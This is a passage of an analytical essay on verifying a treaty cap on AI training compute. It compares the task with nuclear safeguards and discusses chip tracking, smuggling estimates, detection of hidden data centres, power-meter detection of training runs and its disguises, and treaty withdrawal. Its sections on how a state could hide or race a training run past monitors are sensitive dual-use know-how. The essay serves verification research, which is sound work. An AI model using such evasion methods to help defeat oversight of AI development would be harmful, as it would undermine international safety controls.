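The comparison between chips and centrifuges is strongest in manufacturing. Both are specialized machines that few organizations can make, and chips are harder to make in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists several bottlenecks. TSMC dominates both chip production and the packaging that joins chips to their memory, only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. The paper argues that covert factories can't produce frontier AI chips today. This scarcity hinders both sneakout and breakout, because it is hard to equip a secret site or to expand a declared one quickly.

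The existing stock of chips makes sneakout easier, because chips that have already left the factory are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, a research organization, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. It had identified the buildings that hold the chips for only 15 per cent of the total, although it had looked only for large buildings. Governments could do better with inspections and intelligence, but the 15,000 H100-equivalents in the disused aluminium works would be less than 0.5 per cent of the 3.4 million chips with smaller or unknown owners, if each counts as one H100.

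Most of these chips also have legitimate civilian uses. Centrifuges can likewise make reactor fuel, but according to Samore, a cascade designed for that purpose is physically different from one designed for weapons-grade uranium. Chips don't need to be physically converted, although some that serve customers may lack the fast connections required for a large training run. This mainly helps breakout, because a state can start with a large, legal fleet that already works. It also makes diversion somewhat easier to hide.

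Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed to race. They would still keep the chips so that people could continue using today's AI, but would gather them in fewer, monitored sites that other governments could more easily watch and disable. Their plan relies on verification and on governments' willingness to enforce the agreement.

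A finished model is much less like a finished bomb, because it is a file that its owner can easily copy. Enriched uranium is a physical object, and inspectors can often measure weapons too. For example, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, and inspectors told the two apart by their neutron emissions. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that an AI model gives off no comparable signal, although the computing resources behind it leave a measurable footprint.

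Copying helps sneakout most, because the secret run has to stay hidden only until it finishes. The state can then move the file and return the chips to ordinary work. It would still need chips to use the model at scale, so some of the footprint would remain. Copying also means that a breakout must be stopped before the run is complete, because destroying the data centre afterwards would not destroy the copies.

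Models that are already public make the problem worse. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many are available to download. Like partly enriched uranium, these models have already been through much of the process, so the draft sets a lower cap for post-training. Its drafters argue that the 16-chip limit makes an illegally large run on unmonitored hardware infeasibly slow. This holds for a full training run, since 16 H100s at the working speed used earlier would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But they would reach the post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP in about six months, so a patient cheat could exceed that cap with a single cluster that nobody has to register.

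AI also has no agreed point at which breakout is complete. The IAEA's figure for one bomb's worth of uranium gave the nuclear negotiators a common target, although it is only a convention. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that experienced nuclear states have managed with less, while Iran would probably need the full amount or more because of wastage. A compute cap marks where the violation begins, but nobody knows how far beyond it the dangerous capability lies, as Scher and colleagues admit about their own thresholds.

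It can be unclear what counts as winning, even in a simulation with a precise scale of capability. In one of Gan's simulations, the country that is behind advances in secret while the leader observes a 36-month pause. It overtakes the leader's frozen position, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first after restarting. The secret advance succeeds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In a real breakout, similar uncertainty would help the racing state by giving hesitant governments a reason to wait. But the racing state would be uncertain too, and might discover that it had provoked its rivals for an AI model that was not good enough. A state that trains in secret can continue until it is satisfied with its model, provided nobody finds the programme.

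The last difference is that better algorithms reduce the amount of computation needed, whereas a better centrifuge does the work for a bomb faster but leaves the amount of work unchanged. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and another that a single invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold. At the average rate, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years. This also shortens a breakout on declared chips, but it helps sneakout more because a smaller site is easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the required compute falls, finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to become intractable.

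Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes checks to keep new algorithms off monitored chips, which would probably include those in all the largest data centres. It concedes that these checks cannot stop people at a secret site from developing and using their own algorithms.

Growth in the number and speed of chips has a similar effect, even if algorithms don't improve. In Gan's illustrative model, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret if it started cheating on the first day of the pause. If it waited a year while both sides' compute kept growing, it would need only 8.6 months. Inspectors who took ten months to find the cheating would then be too late, though they would have caught it in time at the start of the pause.

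## What monitoring must find in a sneakout

To rule out a sneakout, governments have to show that no forbidden training run is happening anywhere. Inspections can't prove this, because there could always be a run somewhere inspectors didn't look. Finding nothing is evidence of compliance only to the extent that inspectors were likely to find a violation if there was one.

Suppose a government believes there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is cheating, and a year of monitoring finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, that chance falls to about 2 per cent if the monitoring would have caught 80 per cent of violations, but only to about 8 per cent if it would have caught 20 per cent.

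### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten divide monitoring into three tasks. Monitors must prevent the misuse of chips in declared facilities, make sure new chips go to those facilities, and find existing undeclared chips. If monitors account for every new chip, the hidden stock can't grow, so they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, since the other two monitoring tasks have a crude fallback. If monitoring at a declared site leaves doubts, inspectors can cut its power. If chips are leaking out of the supply chain, governments can halt production, since only a handful of factories are involved. But nobody can cut the power to a site they don't know about. Yet the eight proposals for verifying AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared focus more on declared facilities than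 on hidden chips or the supply chain.

They assessed only whether these measures are technically feasible. Shutting down a large data centre would be very expensive, and halting the world's supply of new AI chips would be even more so. Governments might refuse to do either on suspicion alone.

### Tracking chips, and how many go missing

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Monitors would log each new chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging until technicians install it in a monitored facility. If the counts stopped matching, monitors would know that chips were missing, but not where they were or what they were computing.

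AI chip production is so large that losing track of even a small fraction matters. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Half a per cent of those shipments would be enough for a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

American export controls on China, in force since October 2022, provide some evidence of how many chips can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

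Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first started from the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, although courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. After discounting for false reports and scaling up for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI arrived at about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the quantity each was likely to handle, which gave about 700,000. The published figure combines the two estimates.

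The least certain input is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI's central assumption was 25 per cent, within a range of 10 to 80, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two older estimates are broadly compatible with its result, but all three share parts of a method that originated with CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

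Trade records also show gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, looked for individual shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia and identified 50, worth about $13.4 million in total. It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly and believes the true volume is larger. Investigators can evidently prove much less by tracing individual shipments than they can infer from national totals.

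It is hard to know whether a treaty would do better. China has no duty to help enforce American export controls, and selling the restricted chips is legal there, whereas under a cap its government would have promised to declare them. But the known smuggling cases all went through middlemen, and a government that decided to cheat would have much greater resources than they did. Also, a smuggled chip is not necessarily in a secret data centre.

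Even the total number of chips is uncertain. Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier chips appears to be in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in its treatment of Oracle's chips that had inflated the total by about a million. Inspectors with access to company records should do much better than analysts using public sources. But even the optimistic end of AI 2040 Plan A's estimate leaves 0.1 per cent of the world's compute unmonitored, which would have been about 20,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

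### How small a site could matter

On the working figures used earlier, a cluster of 10,000 H100s performs about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a strict limit on training: 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft, 10²⁵ in another, and 10²⁷ in the other two. The cluster would pass 10²⁴ in three days and 10²⁵ in about a month, but would need eight years to reach 10²⁷.

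The hidden cluster would also struggle to match a leading laboratory. According to Epoch AI, the American laboratory xAI had roughly as much compute at the end of 2025 as the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China. If a laboratory of that size put a quarter of its chips into one training run for 100 days, the run would use about 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The hidden cluster would need four and a half years to complete the same run.

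A lower cap means that monitors have to find smaller sites. The table below gives the yearly output of clusters of four sizes and describes how each would look from outside if nobody tried to hide it, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis.

| Cluster | Power | FLOP in a year | Highest proposed cap it would pass in a year | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |
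| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | Air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of its size |
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | 1.25 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | Similar equipment on a much larger scale |

Satellite images are useful mainly for the two larger sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. They therefore consider a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents mostly detectable and expect detection to be much harder below that size.

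The 10-megawatt line is approximate because it comes from one study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, so 10,000 H100s would need closer to 14 megawatts. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so the largest site that can escape notice will hold more computing capacity in future.

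Monitors can also check electricity records. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The disused aluminium works in the earlier example might have much the same electricity bill as a working one. The records cover only power that a utility sells, and monitors need the utility's cooperation to see them. Seismic and acoustic sensors can help confirm a suspicion about a particular site, especially an underground one, but they have to be close to it.

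These detection limits assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

At a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, monitors have a reasonable chance of seeing a site that could break the limit within a year. At 10²⁴ or 10²⁵, they can't rely on physical signs. But a run slightly above 10²⁴ would produce nothing new, because developers had already trained dozens of larger models by mid-2025. A low cap leaves a margin between a small violation and a dangerous one, so monitors can miss the first without missing the second, but better algorithms will shrink that margin.

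### Chips spread across many sites

A violator could also spread the chips across many small sites. The MIRI draft applies its registration limits to the combined total of a networked cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they are in one place, if the connections between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network.

During a visit, an inspector can check where the chips are and how fast their connections are, but it is much harder to establish that the chips are working with others elsewhere. MIRI chose 25 gigabits per second because it is slower than the connections inside AI data centres but faster than almost any home internet service, so ordinary users would not break the rule by accident.

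According to MIRI, secret training of this kind would require tens of thousands of small sites, and technicians would have to visit each one to set it up and maintain it. Such large numbers help the monitors. If there are n sites, and monitors have a chance p of discovering each one independently of the others, the chance that they discover at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If monitors have a one in 5,000 chance of finding each of 20,000 sites, they have about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one. They would still have to recognize it as part of a larger network. The draft would let the United States and China inspect sites at random or on suspicion, and MIRI hopes these inspections would reveal links to other sites in the network. MIRI thinks such an operation is highly unlikely to stay secret. That conclusion is based partly on a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments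 to sizes nobody has tried.

### People who know

People can report what a building is for, which is hard to tell from its appearance or power use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes three layers of verification that rely on personnel: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. A whistleblower programme would give staff a confidential way to report a narrow range of violations. Interviewers would look for inconsistencies between the accounts of people who should know the same facts. Governments could start whistleblower programmes and interviews without new technology, and use them to investigate both hidden and declared sites.

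The formula for scattered sites also applies to people. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 87 per cent. With 50 people, it is about 40 per cent. Small sites are therefore harder to discover through their staff, as well as from the air.

The calculation assumes that each person decides independently. But people the government chose for their loyalty, or who all fear the same punishment, may all keep quiet. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well whistleblower programmes and interviews work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Intelligence agencies can sometimes work without the other state's consent, but third parties can't easily verify their findings.

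### Verifying declared sites

At a declared site, monitors know where the chips are but need to establish what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues ask separately whether the declared work is what the operator claims and whether the chips are also doing undeclared work.

Inspectors can test the operator's register of jobs by choosing entries at random, re-running the work on computers they trust, and comparing the results. Suppose each entry covers one hour's work by 1,000 H100s, or about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. An operator who recorded a forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP as permitted work would need about 7,000 false entries. If inspectors re-ran one entry in every thousand, they would have a 99.9 per cent chance of picking at least one false entry.

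Checking the register by re-running work assumes that honest work gives the same result each time, which engineers can't yet guarantee for every AI workload. Both sides must also trust the inspectors' computers not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Most importantly, re-running can expose a false entry but cannot find work that the operator left out of the register.

Limits on the connections between groups of chips would slow a large training run whether or not the operator declared it. But they don't show what the chips are doing, and they become less effective as developers find ways to train with less communication.

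Inspectors could learn more from a network tap, a device vetted by both sides that copies the data passing between chips. They could then compare that data with the declared work. Security features inside the chips could reduce the margin of error further, but the parties would have to trust the suppliers and might need to replace existing chips.

A power meter is simpler and can reveal a lot about the kind of work under way. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method to find this rhythm and tested it on simulated data. With a meter taking at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

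They then tested eight ways to disguise a run, and only one worked. In its strongest form, it hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day's readings still revealed at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also increased the compute needed by 93 to 267 per cent.

Detectors that learn to recognize AI training from examples may fail on unfamiliar chips or against an unforeseen disguise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) therefore tests a detector that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags anything else. Inspectors need temporary access to the operator's hardware to make the reference recordings that the detector learns from, and the quality of those recordings limits its accuracy.

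A meter is much worse at showing how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, examines this on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. The energy per operation varies, so the same total electricity use can reflect quite different amounts of computation. The paper defines β as the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter can't rule out, divided by what the machine could do at full speed in its declared number format. If β is 0.5, the meter can't rule out hidden computation equal to half that capacity.

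Their upper bound on β fell as they gave inspectors more information or made stronger assumptions:

| What inspectors know or assume, cumulatively | Upper bound on β |
|---|---|
| The power reading, and that the declared work ran in the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again under the same conditions | 0.34 |
| Hidden work needs at least as much energy per operation as the AI workloads they measured | 0.071 |
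| The chip was already in use rather than starting cold | 0.059 |

The bound can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. It is deliberately pessimistic, but in an experiment the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. Real inspectors cannot yet obtain the lower values, because re-running the work under the same conditions requires knowing how fast the chip was running, and they have no deployable way to measure this. The last two rows also depend on assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the machine.

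Hiding even 0.059 of a site's compute would be too much for a strict cap. The experiments do not establish that the same fraction applies to a site with 10,000 H100s, but if it did, the site could hide about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year from the meter, enough to break a cap of 10²⁵. Power meters therefore look more useful for detecting a training run than for measuring a site's total compute.

### Combining the layers

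Because individual methods have weaknesses, Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, but they expect states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers substantially improve them. Inspectors also can't attach a device to a chip they haven't found, so the search for hidden sites depends mostly on chip tracking, physical signs and people.

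If the layers are independent, the chance that at least one of them detects a violation is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the chance that the first layer detects a violation, p₂ the chance that the second does, and so on. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a secret AI site, so any numbers are only illustrative. If four independent layers each had a 40 per cent chance of detecting a violation, together they would detect 87 per cent of violations.

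Suppose that half of all secret programmes are careless and half are careful. Each layer detects 70 per cent of the careless programmes and 10 per cent of the careful ones, so its average is still 40 per cent. Together, the four layers detect more than 99 per cent of the careless programmes but only 34 per cent of the careful ones, or 67 per cent overall. That is 20 percentage points below the 87 per cent they would detect if they were independent, because the layers tend to miss the same programmes. A government that assumed independence would be most overconfident about detecting the careful programmes.

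Some dependence between detection methods seems inevitable. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, but both become less useful as a site gets smaller. A small, loyal staff weakens whistleblower programmes, interviews and human intelligence at once. Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", a claim that is more convincing for layers of different kinds, such as a chip register, a power meter and an engineer's testimony, which usually fail for different reasons.

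Extra layers also produce extra false alarms. If monitors screened 20,000 buildings with a method that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, they would have about 200 innocent buildings to investigate. If they acted only when a second, independent method with the same error rate also flagged a building, they would have about two. But if each method had a 40 per cent chance of detecting a real site, both would flag it only 16 per cent of the time. Governments have to decide whether they fear false alarms or missed sites more, and what to do about findings that remain ambiguous.

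Monitors also have to find the site in time. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in only about a month, and after that the state can copy the model. Buying the chips, preparing the building and hiring the staff would probably take much longer and involve more outsiders, so monitors may have their best chance of stopping a sneakout before anyone switches on the chips.

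## What monitoring must find in a breakout

In a breakout, the racing state openly uses facilities it has already declared, so monitors don't have to search for hidden sites and other governments will soon know about the violation. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing AI 2040 Plan A, write that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. A state that wants to race at full speed will therefore mostly use buildings that inspectors know well.

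The value of monitoring in a breakout depends on how early it warns the other governments and how long it lets them follow the race. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear treaty that distinguished collecting information, judging the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. Collecting information is the hard part in a sneakout, but it is fairly easy in a breakout, where governments lose most of their time judging what they have seen and deciding what to do.

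*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that people underrate the danger of an agreement collapsing. It gives an international slowdown about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, and puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal at around 20 per cent. These are one Plan A co-author's personal estimates, and an agreement can decay without anyone racing, but they suggest that monitors shouldn't spend all their effort on hidden sites.

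### A standard set by time

The IAEA has a standard of this kind for nuclear material. It starts from conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, and one to three weeks for their pure compounds. The estimate is one to three months for either material in irradiated reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. These figures assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the processes and made the rest of the bomb.

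The IAEA then sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion: one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These goals determine how often inspectors visit. The IAEA may allow longer intervals in a state where it has concluded there is no undeclared material.

A complete standard should also include how reliable detection must be. According to the IAEA (2022), a target can include a required probability of detecting the diversion of one bomb's worth of material within a given period. The equivalent for a compute cap might be a 90 per cent chance of detecting a forbidden run at a declared data centre within 48 hours of its start.

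The IAEA's time limits for detection would be too long for a breakout, however. A state with plutonium metal could finish the bomb parts in ten days, almost three weeks before the one-month limit. Even if the limit equalled the conversion time, an alarm on the last permitted day would leave no time to respond. The IAEA also relies partly on deterrence. According to its 2001 glossary, deterrence should be stronger the more a state wants to avoid detection, but a state that races openly is not trying to avoid it. A compute agreement would therefore have to set its limits so that an alarm leaves time to respond before the breakout is complete.

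Monitors could grade data centres by how quickly each could begin a forbidden run. A site whose chips already have fast connections could start within hours, so monitors would need a live feed. If the agreement restricts connections between groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, technicians would have to refit the network before a run, and a weekly check might be enough. If inspectors visit every four weeks, planners should assume that a violation would go unnoticed for the full four weeks, because a state can begin as soon as the inspectors have left. The average would be two weeks if violations began on random days.

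### The signs and their innocent explanations

The table lists the signs of a breakout in a plausible order, assuming that the agreement still binds the state.

| Sign | Is it lawful? | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories recall staff from leave or from abroad | Yes | A product launch or a serious fault |
| Operators switch off customer services | Yes | Maintenance, a power shortage or a cyberattack |
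| Technicians reinstall fast networking | Yes, unless the agreement limits connections | Repairs or an upgrade |
| Operators move chips to larger sites | Yes, with any notice the agreement requires | Replacing old machines, or consolidation under the agreement |
| Someone breaks the inspectors' seals | No, if deliberate | An accident during maintenance |
| Cameras stop transmitting | No, if deliberate | A power cut or faulty equipment |
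| The government expels the inspectors | No | Very few, though it may accuse them of spying |

The order of the steps could vary. A government in a hurry might expel the inspectors first, while a patient one would take all the lawful steps before breaking any rule.

Chip movements are particularly ambiguous. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, even within a country, so a move without notice is a breach whatever its purpose. But the body overseeing the agreement can ask a party to consolidate its chips in fewer facilities, so a convoy taking chips to a larger site may be evidence of compliance.

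The later signs are less ambiguous. The IAEA calls such events anomalies, and its examples include denying inspectors access, detaching seals and tampering with equipment. An anomaly may result from a diversion, or it may prevent the agency from concluding that no diversion has happened. Including the second case is useful in a breakout, because monitors who have lost access probably can't prove that a forbidden run is under way. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume that a party refusing to cooperate has broken the main rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and also make the refusal itself a violation. Governments would then have much less to confirm after a party expelled its monitors.

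Early signs leave the most time to respond but are weak evidence on their own. Several signs together, or the same sign at several sites, are stronger evidence. Suppose there are 50 declared sites, and ordinary faults black out the cameras at each for one day every two years. Some site will lose its cameras about every two weeks, so an outage at one site is weak evidence of a breakout. But if the faults are independent, three or more sites will lose their cameras on the same day less than once in 50 years. A faulty software update could also black out many sites at once, but inspectors who still had access could check that quickly.

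### How much warning is left

Warning time is what remains of the breakout time after the other governments have detected the breakout, confirmed it and decided what to do:

Warning time = breakout time − detection delay − confirmation delay − decision delay

If a breakout takes six months, or 26 weeks, detection might take two of those weeks, about what Heinonen allowed for inspectors to notice undisguised enrichment at an Iranian plant. Confirmation and the decision might together take another six weeks. That would leave 18 weeks, or about four months, to act.

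The next table keeps the breakout time at 26 weeks and varies the delays.

| Case | Weeks to detect | Weeks to confirm and decide | Warning time in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Detection on the first day | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Slow detection | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| Quick confirmation and decision | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| Slow confirmation and decision | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| Both slow | 8 | 16 | 2 |

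Once detection takes only two weeks, speeding it up with better sensors can add at most two weeks of warning. Halving the time for confirmation and decision adds three weeks, and a long argument among governments can use up most of the warning gained from better sensors. Sensors can still help with confirmation if they give governments clearer evidence.

The warning time also depends heavily on the assumed breakout time, because the delays don't shrink with it. With the same eight weeks of delay, a three-month breakout leaves only five weeks of warning, so halving the breakout time cuts the warning by more than two-thirds. A secret head start would shorten the warning further. A state that withdraws lawfully would normally give notice first, and Finke would set the notice period at four months. This would add to the warning if the state respected the cap until the notice expired.

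An agreement's original margin may not last. In Gan's model, the trailing country initially needs 12 months to catch up, but growth in compute cuts this to 5.7 months after two years. Gan models a secret advance, but the same growth would help a country racing openly. An eight-week delay would leave about ten months of warning at the start and less than four months two years later. Gan therefore suggests that a longer agreement needs a response standard that changes with the date, an earlier scheduled restart, or additional safeguards.

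Whether four months is enough depends on the response. Air strikes could begin within days, which is why Crisis Group saw little practical value in a longer breakout time for Iran. But a quick response also requires knowing that a breakout has begun. Slate's *The Trouble With “Breakout Capacity”* (2014) warned that without the monitoring introduced under the interim deal with Iran, there might be no way to tell whether or when one had started.

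Uncertainty about when a breakout began reduces the usable warning time. Suppose governments detect a breakout but can't tell whether it began two weeks ago or six. To be sure of acting before it finishes, they have to assume six, which leaves them four weeks less to act than if they knew it had begun two weeks ago.

### After the inspectors leave

A racing state can end most monitoring in a day. It can expel the inspectors, cut the camera feeds, disconnect the power meters and network taps, and refuse requests to re-run jobs or interview staff. An engineer could still contact a foreign government, but no longer through an agreed and protected channel.

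The remaining option is national technical means. Satellites can show that a large data centre's cooling equipment is still running or that builders are adding another hall. But a data centre serving customers also uses power and gives off heat, so running cooling equipment doesn't show what the chips are doing. Intercepted messages or a spy might reveal that, although the racing state will expect both.

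For a while after a breakout, outsiders can use the inspectors' last chip count to estimate roughly when a run could finish at the earliest. If the inspectors counted 100,000 H100-equivalents at the site, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take nearly five months on the working figures used earlier. If the state then brings in 50,000 more chips, the same run would take just over three months. The estimate becomes less reliable with every delivery that outsiders can't count, and a better algorithm could make it wrong even if no chips arrive.

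Outsiders may not know when the race has ended, either. A nuclear programme often reveals itself by testing a weapon. The Arms Control Association thought that American intelligence and the International Monitoring System, a network built to verify the nuclear test ban, would very likely detect any Iranian test. A state can skip the test, but it will then be less confident that its warhead works. According to Slate, eight of the nine nuclear-armed states openly tested weapons before deploying them, while Israel appears to have carried out a secret test.

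The end of a training run has no comparable signature. The developers can test the finished model on the same chips. A drop in power use might mean that the run is complete or that a cable has failed. If the developers immediately use the chips to run the new model, power use may not drop. The power rhythm that distinguishes training from other work is little help without a meter at the site.

Other governments may therefore have to choose a response without knowing whether the run has finished. They may attack the data centre when the racing state may already have copied the finished model elsewhere, or give up while they could still stop the run because they wrongly believe it is over. The racing state can exploit this uncertainty by claiming success before the run finishes or by staying silent after it does.

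The table compares the task for monitors in each route.

| | Sneakout | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| What is hidden | The forbidden run, and often the site and its chips | Very little at first, but the progress and end of the run after inspectors leave |
| Which error matters most | Missing the violation, because nobody then responds | Raising the alarm too late, although a false alarm over lawful preparations could start a race |
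| Value of speed | High once the chips are running, but purchases and construction may give monitors months to notice | Very high throughout, because each week of delay is a week less to act |
| Value of certainty | High, because the accused government denies everything and others need persuading | High for the early, lawful signs, but much lower after an expulsion, when waiting for proof uses up the warning time |

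## Withdrawal clauses and the lawful exit

A state may be able to exceed a compute cap lawfully by first withdrawing from the treaty that sets it. Arms-control treaties usually let a party leave after a few months' notice, and once the notice period ends, the party may do what the treaty forbade. The terms of exit affect how much warning the other parties get and whether a dissatisfied state has a reason to cheat instead of leaving.

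### Why treaties have exits

Governments are reluctant to make permanent promises about their own security, so a withdrawal clause makes them more willing to sign. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, describe how this affected the negotiation of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). American negotiators insisted on a withdrawal clause because they thought the Senate would require one. West Germany and Italy worried that NATO might dissolve, and did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever while the nuclear powers kept theirs. The Soviet Union considered a clause unnecessary, because a sovereign state could always leave, and feared that an explicit clause might suggest otherwise.

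Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, reproduced in the UN disarmament office's *Text of the Treaty*, allows a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must notify all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance and state what the events were.

Most of this wording came from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. That treaty also required three months' notice, but no reasons (Hansard, the British parliamentary record, 1963). During the NPT talks, Romania objected to the statement of reasons, and Brazil objected to involving the Security Council because its members might not all be parties to the treaty. Egypt wanted a stricter rule that let a state leave only if someone had violated the treaty or supplied nuclear weapons to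 another country. The final text requires reasons but lets the leaving state judge them. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Security Council may review the grounds but not veto the exit.

Joyner (2012) treats Article X as explicit permission for a state to end its obligations unilaterally, while Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) stress that the right is qualified. In practice, the qualification is a weak barrier, because nobody else can overrule the leaving state's decision. The negotiators mostly imagined a state leaving because another party had cheated or an outsider had acted. According to Nielsen and Simpson, they gave little thought to a state that leaves without any such cause, the case that matters most for a breakout.

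### Two American withdrawals

The United States has twice used a six-month version of this clause. On 13 December 2001, it gave notice that it was leaving the ABM Treaty. The diplomatic note, in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited as extraordinary events the spread of weapons of mass destruction to states and other groups, and several countries' development of long-range missiles. It did not accuse Russia of a violation. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, accepted that the treaty gave the United States this right but called the decision a mistake, though not a surprise. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

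"Extraordinary events" can therefore include a threat from third countries that has been growing for years. A state leaving a compute cap could probably cite an outsider's progress or a new algorithm. The ABM case also shows that a state can do much of its preparation within the rules before it gives notice. The treaty banned tests of sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. This left room to test fixed systems on land. Bush announced the withdrawal just over a week after the third successful test of parts of a missile shield, according to PBS (2001). A state planning a large training run could likewise build the power supply and write the software before telling anyone it meant to leave.

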